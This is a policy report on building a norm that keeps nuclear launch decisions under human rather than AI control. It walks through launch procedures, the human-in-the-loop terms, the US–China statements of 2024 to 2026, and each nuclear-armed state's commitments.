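# Building a norm against AI control of nuclear launch decisions before any harm

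## How nuclear launch decisions are made and what a norm is

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all nine except Israel and North Korea have said, in differing words, that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons or over the decision to use them. The presidents of the United States and China made a joint statement to this effect in November 2024. No artificial intelligence (AI) system has ever caused a nuclear launch, and these governments are trying to establish a norm, roughly a shared rule of conduct, against one doing so.

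A decision to launch nuclear weapons comes at the end of a longer process. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the term for the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. By one estimate, the American version has about 250 separate systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" requirement it has to meet. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, even in the middle of an attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These two requirements conflict. A machine that could launch with nobody left alive to command it would help guarantee a response to an attack, but it would also raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

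### A launch, step by step

The American sequence is the easiest to follow because the United States publishes far more about its arrangements than China or India does. Machines already do most of the detection, starting with satellites whose infrared sensors pick up the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile almost as soon as it lifts off. Ground stations pass the data to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and a command centre in the Pentagon. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of American launch authority, radars at five sites from California to Greenland can then track an intercontinental missile from about ten minutes after launch. The military wants both kinds of evidence. The Congressional Research Service's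 *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the warning system compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so a fault in one is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

At the next step, warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM judge how confident they are that an attack is under way, and report to their commanders. Software could make that judgement instead, but experts disagree about whether this would help. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, note that AI could make early warning more accurate, with fewer false positives (alarms when there is no attack) and fewer false negatives (missed attacks). Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that heavier reliance on AI may raise the risk of both. Experience cannot settle the disagreement, because there have been very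 few nuclear crises on which to train or test such a system.

If the warning looks credible, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference until the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once. STRATCOM's commander would then set out the options. Planners prepare these years ahead, and a military aide who follows the president everywhere carries them in a briefcase, the "football", in a form one former aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". If none of the options fits, STRATCOM can write a new plan, though in a crisis there would be time only for a small one, and lawyers would still have to review it. AI could draft and compare options much faster than a planning staff can. Drafting them would also give it considerable influence over the outcome, because the listed options largely determine what a leader can order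 in a hurry.

Then the president alone decides. No general or member of Congress has to agree, and none can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, reports that missiles from Russia could reach American territory in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines close to the coast in perhaps half that time. Detecting the attack, assessing it and sending orders take up part of this time. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to fire before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to review the information and decide. The president might have to decide before radar had confirmed the satellite warning.

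The ten-minute deadline applies only to a leader who wants to launch before assessing the damage. A president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and bombers can take off early in a crisis. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that in some scenarios leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. The deadline is real, but it comes partly from policy, and a state that finds it too short has options other than a faster decision-maker. A machine that made the launch decision would replace the person whose role the norm is meant to protect. Automatic retaliation systems, which would launch after an attack with little or no further human decision, come closest to replacing that person.

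Once the president has chosen, he uses a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to prove to the command centre that the order comes from the one person entitled to give it. The code does not fire anything itself. Officers at the centre turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Software could easily check the code and send the message without them, but it would be worse at noticing that the order made no sense in the circumstances.

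Finally, crews carry out the order. They open a safe, compare the codes in the message with their own, and take out their launch keys. Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and a crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused. The first missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile once it has launched. A machine that launched land-based missiles when the message arrived would save very little time, and it would remove the last people who could refuse.

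How much those people matter depends on who starts the process. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. The second kind has no deadline. Feaver told the US Senate in 2017 that a president who ordered an unprompted strike would need many people to cooperate, and that "they would be asking questions that would slow down that process". Automating the lower steps would remove this source of delay even if the president still made the decision.

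Other states organise launch decisions differently and disclose less about them. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research indicating that China's orders for a nuclear campaign would most likely go from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, directly to the launch units. In India, a political council has the power to authorise use, and a separate executive council advises it. All these systems still have to warn leaders in time and carry out their orders, so machines could be used at the same points in each, even where outsiders cannot see who holds which role.

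### Rule-based automation and trained AI

Whether AI is already part of this process depends on what one means by AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Distinguishing two kinds of software resolves much of this disagreement.

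Older automation follows rules written by engineers. A warning program might raise an alert when a heat source is brighter than a set threshold and moves along a path that fits a missile. Missile early-warning systems work broadly like this, and they pass the result to human operators for validation. An engineer can read the rules, work out in advance what the program will do with a given input, and trace a mistake to the line that caused it. But the program can handle only what its engineers foresaw. Saltini (2023) observes in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that rule-based systems do well with predictable inputs and badly in complex, uncertain situations.

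Trained AI gets its behaviour from data. Developers show a model a very large number of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit. Nobody writes the resulting rule or can simply read it off afterwards, which is why people call such models "black boxes". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained this way. They can handle situations that no programmer listed, but they can also give wrong answers with great confidence, and it may be impossible to say why. Models have become far more capable since Saltini wrote, but this does not make their workings understandable or supply the missing record of nuclear crises to train them on.

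Many trained models give the same output every time they receive the same input, but their users have no way of knowing beforehand what that output will be for an input nobody has tried. The contrast is therefore not quite between predictable and random machines, as people sometimes describe it.

The claims above are easier to reconcile if we separate rule-based programs from trained models. Rule-based programs have been in nuclear command since the Cold War. Trained models are starting to be used in peripheral roles. The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, reports from the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that AI in nuclear command is believed to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. That may change. STRATCOM told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making",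 and that it saw opportunities to bring them into the nuclear systems architecture. This seems to conflict with the view that nobody plans to bring AI into nuclear command, unless that view refers only to the launch decision itself.

A crude rule-based device can take a launch decision away from people as completely as the most advanced trained model can, so a ban on only modern AI would not cover such devices.

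### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. In 2012, the US Department of Defense described conventional weapons of this kind as systems that require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without any human involvement.

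Having a human in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a computer concludes that an attack is under way and selects a retaliatory strike, but the officer in charge is confused, cut off or dead. The missiles will launch if the officer is on the loop, but not if the officer is in the loop, because then a launch requires approval. An officer on the loop can formally veto the strike, but must become confident that the computer is wrong, and act, within the few minutes that missile flight times allow. Some armed forces may accept that risk for conventional air defence, where a mistaken shot is a limited disaster, but the harm from a mistaken nuclear launch has no such limit.

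Governments have not agreed on which of these arrangements "human control" means. Su and colleagues note that each country has its own understanding, and may equate the phrase with a human in the loop, a human on the loop or something else. Each phrase also describes only one step in the process. For example, a president can be in the loop for the order to launch while trained models produce the warning he sees without any meaningful human check.

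### Norms, laws, habits and taboos

Saalman describes norms as "shared rules of conduct". For this report, the definition also needs to cover what happens when a state breaks the rule. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and a state that violates it is expected to offer an excuse or draws condemnation.

A norm differs from a habit because other people consider it wrong to break one. The United States always keeps a flying command post ready to take off within minutes. If it stopped, foreign governments would want to know why, but they would not accuse it of wrongdoing. A norm also differs from a law. States make law by treaty or by custom that they accept as binding, and a breach gives other states a legal complaint. Norms can exist without a law, and some treaties have very little normative force. Cortino and Murphy point out that no legal framework currently requires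 nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. Instead, there are mostly political declarations, which are public commitments that are not legally binding. These are evidence that a norm may be forming, but they don't prove that one exists, since a government can make a declaration without expecting itself or anyone else to follow it.

A taboo is a norm so strong that people do not even consider the forbidden act. The standard example is the nuclear taboo, the widely shared view that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable, not just unwise. No state has used one in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although governments still make detailed plans to use them and the United States has never promised not to use them first. Scholars disagree about how much of that restraint comes from moral revulsion and how much from fear of retaliation.

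Campaigners hope to reproduce the stigma of nuclear weapons, the disgrace that discourages the use of a weapon or practice even where no law forbids it. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* argues that the process that established nuclear taboos can also stigmatise unethical uses of AI. Perhaps it can, but the comparison leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Photographs and survivors had shown the world what the weapon did before anyone spoke of a nuclear taboo.

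A norm against AI control of launch decisions is pre-emptive, meaning that its supporters promote it before the conduct it forbids has caused harm. Theories of how norms arise differ on whether this can work. Campaigns against a weapon usually face states that own it and want to keep it, but most of the governments concerned here say they do not want to let a machine decide. If they mean it, the prohibition does not require them to give up anything they want, so their restraint is very weak evidence of whether the norm has any force. A government that did not mean it would have the forbidden practice inside its most secret systems, where nobody abroad could see it and object.

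## The United States–China statement of November 2024 and the summits since

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held their last meeting as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the White House (2024) account, both affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a radio report from the summit.

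### How the two governments reached the sentence

American officials had wanted a statement like this for at least a year. In November 2023, just before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had promised to leave nuclear decisions to people. He added that Washington would welcome the same promise from China and Russia.

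Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the AI talks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. They announced no agreement and no date for another round.

China's reluctance probably came more from its approach to nuclear diplomacy than from any wish to let machines make launch decisions. Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks with Washington on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A promise about launch decisions, made at American request, could look like the start of such talks. In July 2024 China also suspended the two countries' briefly revived arms control discussions to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

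AI was an easier subject than arms control. During 2024 each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations General Assembly, and according to the White House account of the Lima meeting, the presidents were building on this cooperation. The sentence on nuclear weapons is in the same paragraph of that account, between a sentence about promoting "AI for good for all" and one about developing military AI prudently. This placement may have let China accept a nuclear commitment without appearing to take part in arms control.

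Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the agreement was an important first step for the two powers in addressing a long-term strategic risk. The next step would fall to Donald Trump, who was due to take office in January. NHPR reported that Biden wanted to cement the gains he had made with Xi before then. Sullivan saw some continuity in Trump's choices of Mike Waltz as national security adviser and Marco Rubio as secretary of state, but he singled out their focus on the challenges posed by China. That focus gave reason to expect continued rivalry, but no assurance that the new administration would maintain the agreement with Beijing.

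### What the two presidents did and did not agree

Biden and Xi signed nothing, although people often call the result a joint statement. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the two differ a good deal. The American account lists Biden's complaints about unfair trade practices, cyberattacks and Chinese support for Russia's defence industry, while the Chinese one emphasises Xi's "red lines", such as Taiwan. But China's foreign ministry matched the American account in reporting that the presidents had affirmed the need for human control of nuclear decisions. Officials probably agreed on the wording beforehand, which makes it better evidence of China's position than an American summary alone.

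The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Read literally, it rules out any machine that takes the decision away from people, including crude rule-based devices that a ban on modern AI would not cover. But the surrounding paragraph is about AI, so a government with an old automatic system could argue that the presidents were not discussing such systems.

The verb "maintain" is convenient for both sides because it implies that they already have human control and could comply without changing anything. Outsiders have no way to check whether either country has such control. The presidents did not define "control", and they referred only to the decision itself, which leaves each government free to use AI in producing the warnings and options that a leader sees before deciding.

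They also did not say how either country would show that it was complying, who would discuss the matter next, or what would happen after a breach. "Affirmed the need" is weaker than a promise to act, and it creates no legal obligation.

In the same White House account, Biden welcomed specific steps that China had taken against illegal drugs. It had put 55 synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under legal control, closed online platforms and companies that sold precursors, and arrested people connected to the trade. An American official could check much of that list. The sentence on nuclear weapons includes no such list, and one would have been hard to write because each government would have had to describe command arrangements that it keeps secret. Insisting on a more demanding text might well have prevented any agreement.

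### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The AI talks did not resume when Trump took office. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described a planned meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under his administration. So for about a year and a half, the governments had no formal AI talks in which either could have asked what the other meant by human control.

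Trump and Xi discussed both AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, but apparently as separate subjects. They agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Trump claimed that Xi gave "a very positive response" to the idea of denuclearisation, but added, "I don't want to say anybody committed". The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

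Wang said instead that Trump and Xi had agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Among nuclear strategists, strategic stability means roughly that neither side would gain by striking first. The Chinese phrase is much broader, and Arms Control Today judges that it refers as much to politics and economics as to the military balance. The White House adopted the phrase in a fact sheet two days later. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, lists it among the main outcomes, together with an agreement that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon". A reader who saw "strategic stability" in the headlines could easily have thought the summit dealt with nuclear weapons more than it did.

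AI was much more prominent when Xi visited Washington in September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, whereas Xi said that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control".

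The phrase Xi used in Washington resembles the one the presidents used in Lima, but it refers to human control of a technology rather than of a decision. A government could control the technology without keeping people in control of the decision. For example, a general staff could build a system to launch missiles after an attack, test it thoroughly, and keep the power to switch it off. Engineers would usually say this system was under human control, because it would do exactly what its owners wanted, but a machine would still decide whether to launch.

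During the visit, the governments agreed to establish a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The work on crisis communications may matter more for nuclear launch, because a working line to the other capital is one of the few things that could help a leader who doubts a computer's warning of an attack. Wang said the leaders also agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), from the Indian news agency PTI.

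The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the American account, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". That term could leave a crude rule-based device outside a ban, since hardly anyone would call such a device super intelligence.

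### Shenzhen and Scott Bessent's account

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the APEC summit. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI", the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and that competition over AI would not affect this.

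Bessent's remarks, as Reuters quotes them, do not mention nuclear weapons, but they cover nuclear use by implication, since any nuclear launch would be a major military action. He therefore described something broader than the Lima sentence, but also weaker. Biden and Xi had affirmed human *control* over the decision, while Bessent spoke of a human being *involved*, and at one point of humans being involved in military decisions that SI makes. An officer who is only on the loop is involved, and so, arguably, is one who switched on an automatic system the week before, but neither could easily claim to control the decision.

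The wider scope will also tempt governments to interpret the rule loosely, because armed forces have strong reasons to automate conventional warfare and nobody has said where an ordinary military action becomes a major one. If governments get used to interpreting the rule loosely for drones and air defence, the nuclear part may weaken as well. A rule about nuclear launch alone is easier to recognise and keep. However, a general principle that people must authorise serious violence might eventually give the nuclear rule more support than it could get alone.

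China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting does not confirm what Bessent said. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi had said almost exactly this in Washington. The account does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. It presents the remarks on AI as something Xi urged, not something the two sides agreed on. The agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

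The leaders may have agreed on military AI and Beijing preferred to describe the agreement vaguely, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into something more definite. Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and he was speaking in a television interview, where people choose their words less carefully than diplomats drafting a text. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's account seems to be good evidence of what the Trump administration is willing to say in public, but much weaker evidence of what China has accepted.

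### The declaration with Putin

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the three presidents issued a written declaration. The summit was a rare opportunity to extend the Lima sentence to Russia, the other country that the United States had asked for such a promise in 2024. Trump had insisted that nuclear arms control be a central topic.

The declaration does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four short points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum products, and the limits the three governments want to place on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear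 weapons.

They gave no date for the dialogue. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, reporting for Reuters, called the declaration symbolic and noted that it had no arms control commitments. Putin conceded that it did not set ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but added, "We need much more than rhetoric."

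The omission of AI does not imply a rejection, since the text is very short and there is no public record of whether anyone proposed a sentence on launch decisions. But the presidents did mention petroleum products, and a sentence about human control would have been easy to add. At the least, none of them seems to have cared enough about it to insist.

The sentence they did include has a history relevant to the one they left out. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it in Geneva in 1985. It has no definitions, no verification and no legal force, yet it has outlasted the Soviet Union and seven American presidencies. The leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022. The following month Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin had put his nuclear forces on special alert. The sentence did not stop Russia from making nuclear threats soon after endorsing it,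 but it did serve a limited function of a norm by giving other governments agreed words with which to criticise those threats.

### A surviving precedent or an empty phrase

The Lima agreement arguably survived the change of president. Trump's administration had no obligation to Biden's, and Trump is hostile to restrictions on AI. Yet a senior member of his cabinet presented human involvement in military decisions as a diplomatic success, when he could have left it out. Xi has now spoken of human control to two American presidents. If he had raised the idea only as a gesture to Biden at the end of his term, it would probably have disappeared by 2026.

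The commitment survived, but in a weaker form. The Lima sentence named nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. Xi's later phrase is about AI in general. Bessent's is about military action in general, and Xinhua did not report it. The declaration with Putin covers nuclear weapons but leaves out AI. The 1985 formula lasted because leaders repeated it word for word, which made it easy to see who had endorsed it and to quote it back at them. Nobody can do this with the AI commitment, because its wording changes at each meeting.

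Beijing and Washington can preserve diplomatic wording when they care about it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", a formula that American officials have used for decades. When the State Department removed a similar line from its website in February 2025, China's foreign ministry publicly demanded a correction. Like the commitment to human control of nuclear decisions, the formula has no verification mechanism. It carries weight because one side checks for it and complains when it is missing. The norm of human control would be much stronger if dropping the word "nuclear" could draw a similar protest.

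The evidence supports the second reading more than the first, though "without content" is too harsh. Leaders of both countries still find it useful to be seen supporting human control, and neither government has claimed a right to let a machine make launch decisions. But in the two years since the Lima statement, neither has publicly added a definition or a means of verification.

The Super Intelligence Dialogue could now take up Sullivan's second step as a question about AI, or the three-power dialogue could take it up as a question about nuclear risk. The danger is that each group of officials will consider it the other's responsibility. The nuclear dialogue has the advantage of including Russia, which did not take part in the Lima meeting and has the most to explain about automatic retaliation.

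## What each nuclear-armed state has committed itself to

The promise in Lima was new for China but not for the United States, which had been making similar ones since 2022. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had set up, urged key states to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also urged Washington to discuss AI and crisis stability separately with Russia and China. Seven governments have since made statements of this kind, but none used the commission's exact wording. The statements differ in which steps of a launch they cover and in how easily a later government could drop them.

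### The United States, Britain and France

Britain made the earliest commitment in the Arms Control Association's survey. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, it promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments. The strategy is a policy paper, so a later government could replace it.

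A few weeks later Britain, France and the United States made a joint commitment in a working paper dated 29 July 2022. They submitted it to that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, which members hold every few years to review how the treaty is working. The three governments promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. Governments use working papers to tell other delegations what they think, and the papers have no legal force.

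The wording is broader than the commission's. "Informing" covers the warnings and options that reach a leader, and "executing" covers the orders and the crews. In a less famous paragraph of the paper, the three governments also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The paragraph does not mention AI, but Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) consider it relevant to AI in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. This promise may matter as much as the sentence on human control, since a leader with two minutes to decide is unlikely to do much more than approve what the computer recommends.

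In October 2022 the Biden administration put the commitment into its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an American administration's nuclear doctrine. It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. No other nuclear-armed government has said that people must also control the decision to stop.

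But doctrine is easy to change. Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, welcomed the American promise but called such commitments "time and circumstance dependent". Greene argued that the US military saw no need for autonomous nuclear weapons partly because it did not see other nuclear powers building them, and that American officials might reconsider if Russia or China built them.

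In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. This is the only national commitment that a legislature has put into statute, so a president cannot repeal it by publishing a new posture review. But it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", not a prohibition with a penalty. Congress also protected human action only in carrying out the president's decisions, on the assumption that a president will have made one.

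The Trump administration renewed the commitment in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, promising to keep a human in the loop, "in all cases", for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use. The new version leaves out the words "all actions critical to". This could be ordinary editing, but the older text seems to require a person at every critical step, whereas one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer one. Other delegations had a chance to ask about the change at a voluntary side event that the U.S. government held at the conference to discuss its report.

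None of these texts commits a state to keeping AI out of nuclear operations. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). The American position is that people will stay in the process while AI does more and more of the work around them.

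France has published less than its two allies. Its national report for the 2026 conference, which it apparently submitted a year early, refers to the 2022 working paper under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". The report adds nothing to that paper, but France has kept the same wording, and other governments can hold it to that.

### Russia and China

For years Russia said nothing comparable about nuclear weapons. In its comments on a December 2024 General Assembly resolution about military AI, it called human control of AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint". But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, since governments do use these phrases to mean different things, but it also suits a state that wants no outside limits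 on its weapons.

Russia went further in its national report to the conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026. It wrote that it ensures human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" where nuclear weapons are concerned, with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. It called this approach an "immutable constant" amid technological progress. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), from the nuclear policy newsletter Strategic Simplicity, described the passage as encouraging, and its author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it.

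The passage does not name AI, and Russia presented it as a description of its existing practice. The English versions in circulation differ slightly, and the one in the Arms Control Association's survey is an unofficial machine translation, so an argument should not depend on a single word such as "decisive". Russia also tied the passage to two firmer texts, its Military Doctrine and its Basic Principles of State Policy, which both reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. But neither document clearly rules out a system that acts on a decision he made in advance.

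The Lima sentence is still China's only commitment specifically about nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China added that people must bear the final responsibility and that every relevant weapons system must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The white paper carries more weight than a summit summary because it is an authoritative statement of Chinese government policy, but it covers nuclear weapons only by implication.

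The phrase "unauthorized actions" suggests that Beijing worries mainly about weapons acting without orders from the top. China's Foreign Ministry puts the same emphasis on control from the top in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Its passage on command describes a "highly centralized" system that ensures "the strictest and most accurate execution of orders of the Central Military Commission", though it does not mention AI. Leaders who think this way have a strong reason of their own to forbid a machine from starting a nuclear war, but much less reason to object to a machine that carries out their orders exactly, which the American, British and French wording would restrict.

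### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India has made the shortest commitment. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". A speech has less formal standing than a statute or white paper, but Misri's statement is clear and specific to nuclear weapons.

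Pakistan's position is less direct. Commenting on the same resolution as Russia, it noted that some states had committed themselves to meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". Pakistan is not a nuclear-weapon state as the NPT defines the term, so, read strictly, it was supporting a commitment by other governments and asking for more such commitments, rather than making one itself. Its endorsement of an international document in Seoul in 2024 is better evidence that it accepts the principle for itself.

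Israel and North Korea, the two states without such a commitment, also did not endorse the documents from the two most recent summits on military AI. Israel has a reason for silence because it does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and a promise about who controls them would reveal that it does. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces comes close to the opposite of such a commitment, since it provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. This may mean only that officers have standing orders to launch, but North Korea has not said so.

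The commitments differ most in how much of the launch process they cover:

| State | Wording | Document and standing | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" the president's decisions | National report, 2026 (diplomatic paper). Similar wording in the 2022 posture review (doctrine), narrower wording in section 1638 (law) | Warning and advice, decision, execution |
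| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 (policy paper), plus the joint working paper | All three, through the working paper |
| France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Joint working paper, July 2022, recalled in its national report (diplomatic papers) | Warning and advice, decision, execution |
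| Russia | human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report, 2026 (diplomatic paper) | Not specified |
| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' statement in Lima, November 2024, plus a general passage in the 2025 white paper (policy) | Decision |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Foreign secretary's speech, February 2026 | Decision |
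| Pakistan | "supports" meaningful human control over "employment decisions" | Comments to the United Nations (diplomatic paper), plus the Seoul document | Decision, and all three through the Seoul document |
| Israel | None found | None | None |
| North Korea | None found | None | None |

### The sentence that left the Political Declaration

Attempts to get many governments to agree on one text have been less successful. In February 2023 the State Department presented a draft Political Declaration on the military use of AI at a conference in The Hague. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, one of the draft's main proposals was that states keep human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions, in the same words the three allies had used in 2022.

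When the United States opened the declaration to other governments that November, the text no longer included the sentence. According to Su and colleagues, US consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed this version, which did not mention the subject.

The official explanation is a little puzzling, because Britain and France had already accepted the same words. Allies without nuclear weapons may have hesitated instead. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons might not want to endorse a rule about the proper way to use them. When the sentence reappeared in Seoul the following year, it included the clause "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which would address this concern. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the sentence was dropped because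 some governments thought it too accepting of nuclear weapons, not because anyone wanted machines to launch them.

### Seoul and A Coruña

The conference in The Hague was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. More than 50 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its general "Call to Action". The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

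The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". The fifth paragraph of REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) restored the lost sentence and called human control and involvement in nuclear decisions "especially crucial". About 60 countries endorsed the document, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, making it the widest agreement yet on the allied wording. It is not legally binding, and AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) noted that it sets out no penalties for violations.

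China sent a representative to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* counts it among roughly 30 governments that attended and declined. China's embassy in Seoul did not respond when AFP asked for comment, so its objection is unclear. China may have objected to any of the twenty paragraphs, or to a process led by American allies. India did not endorse the Blueprint either, and Russia was again not invited.

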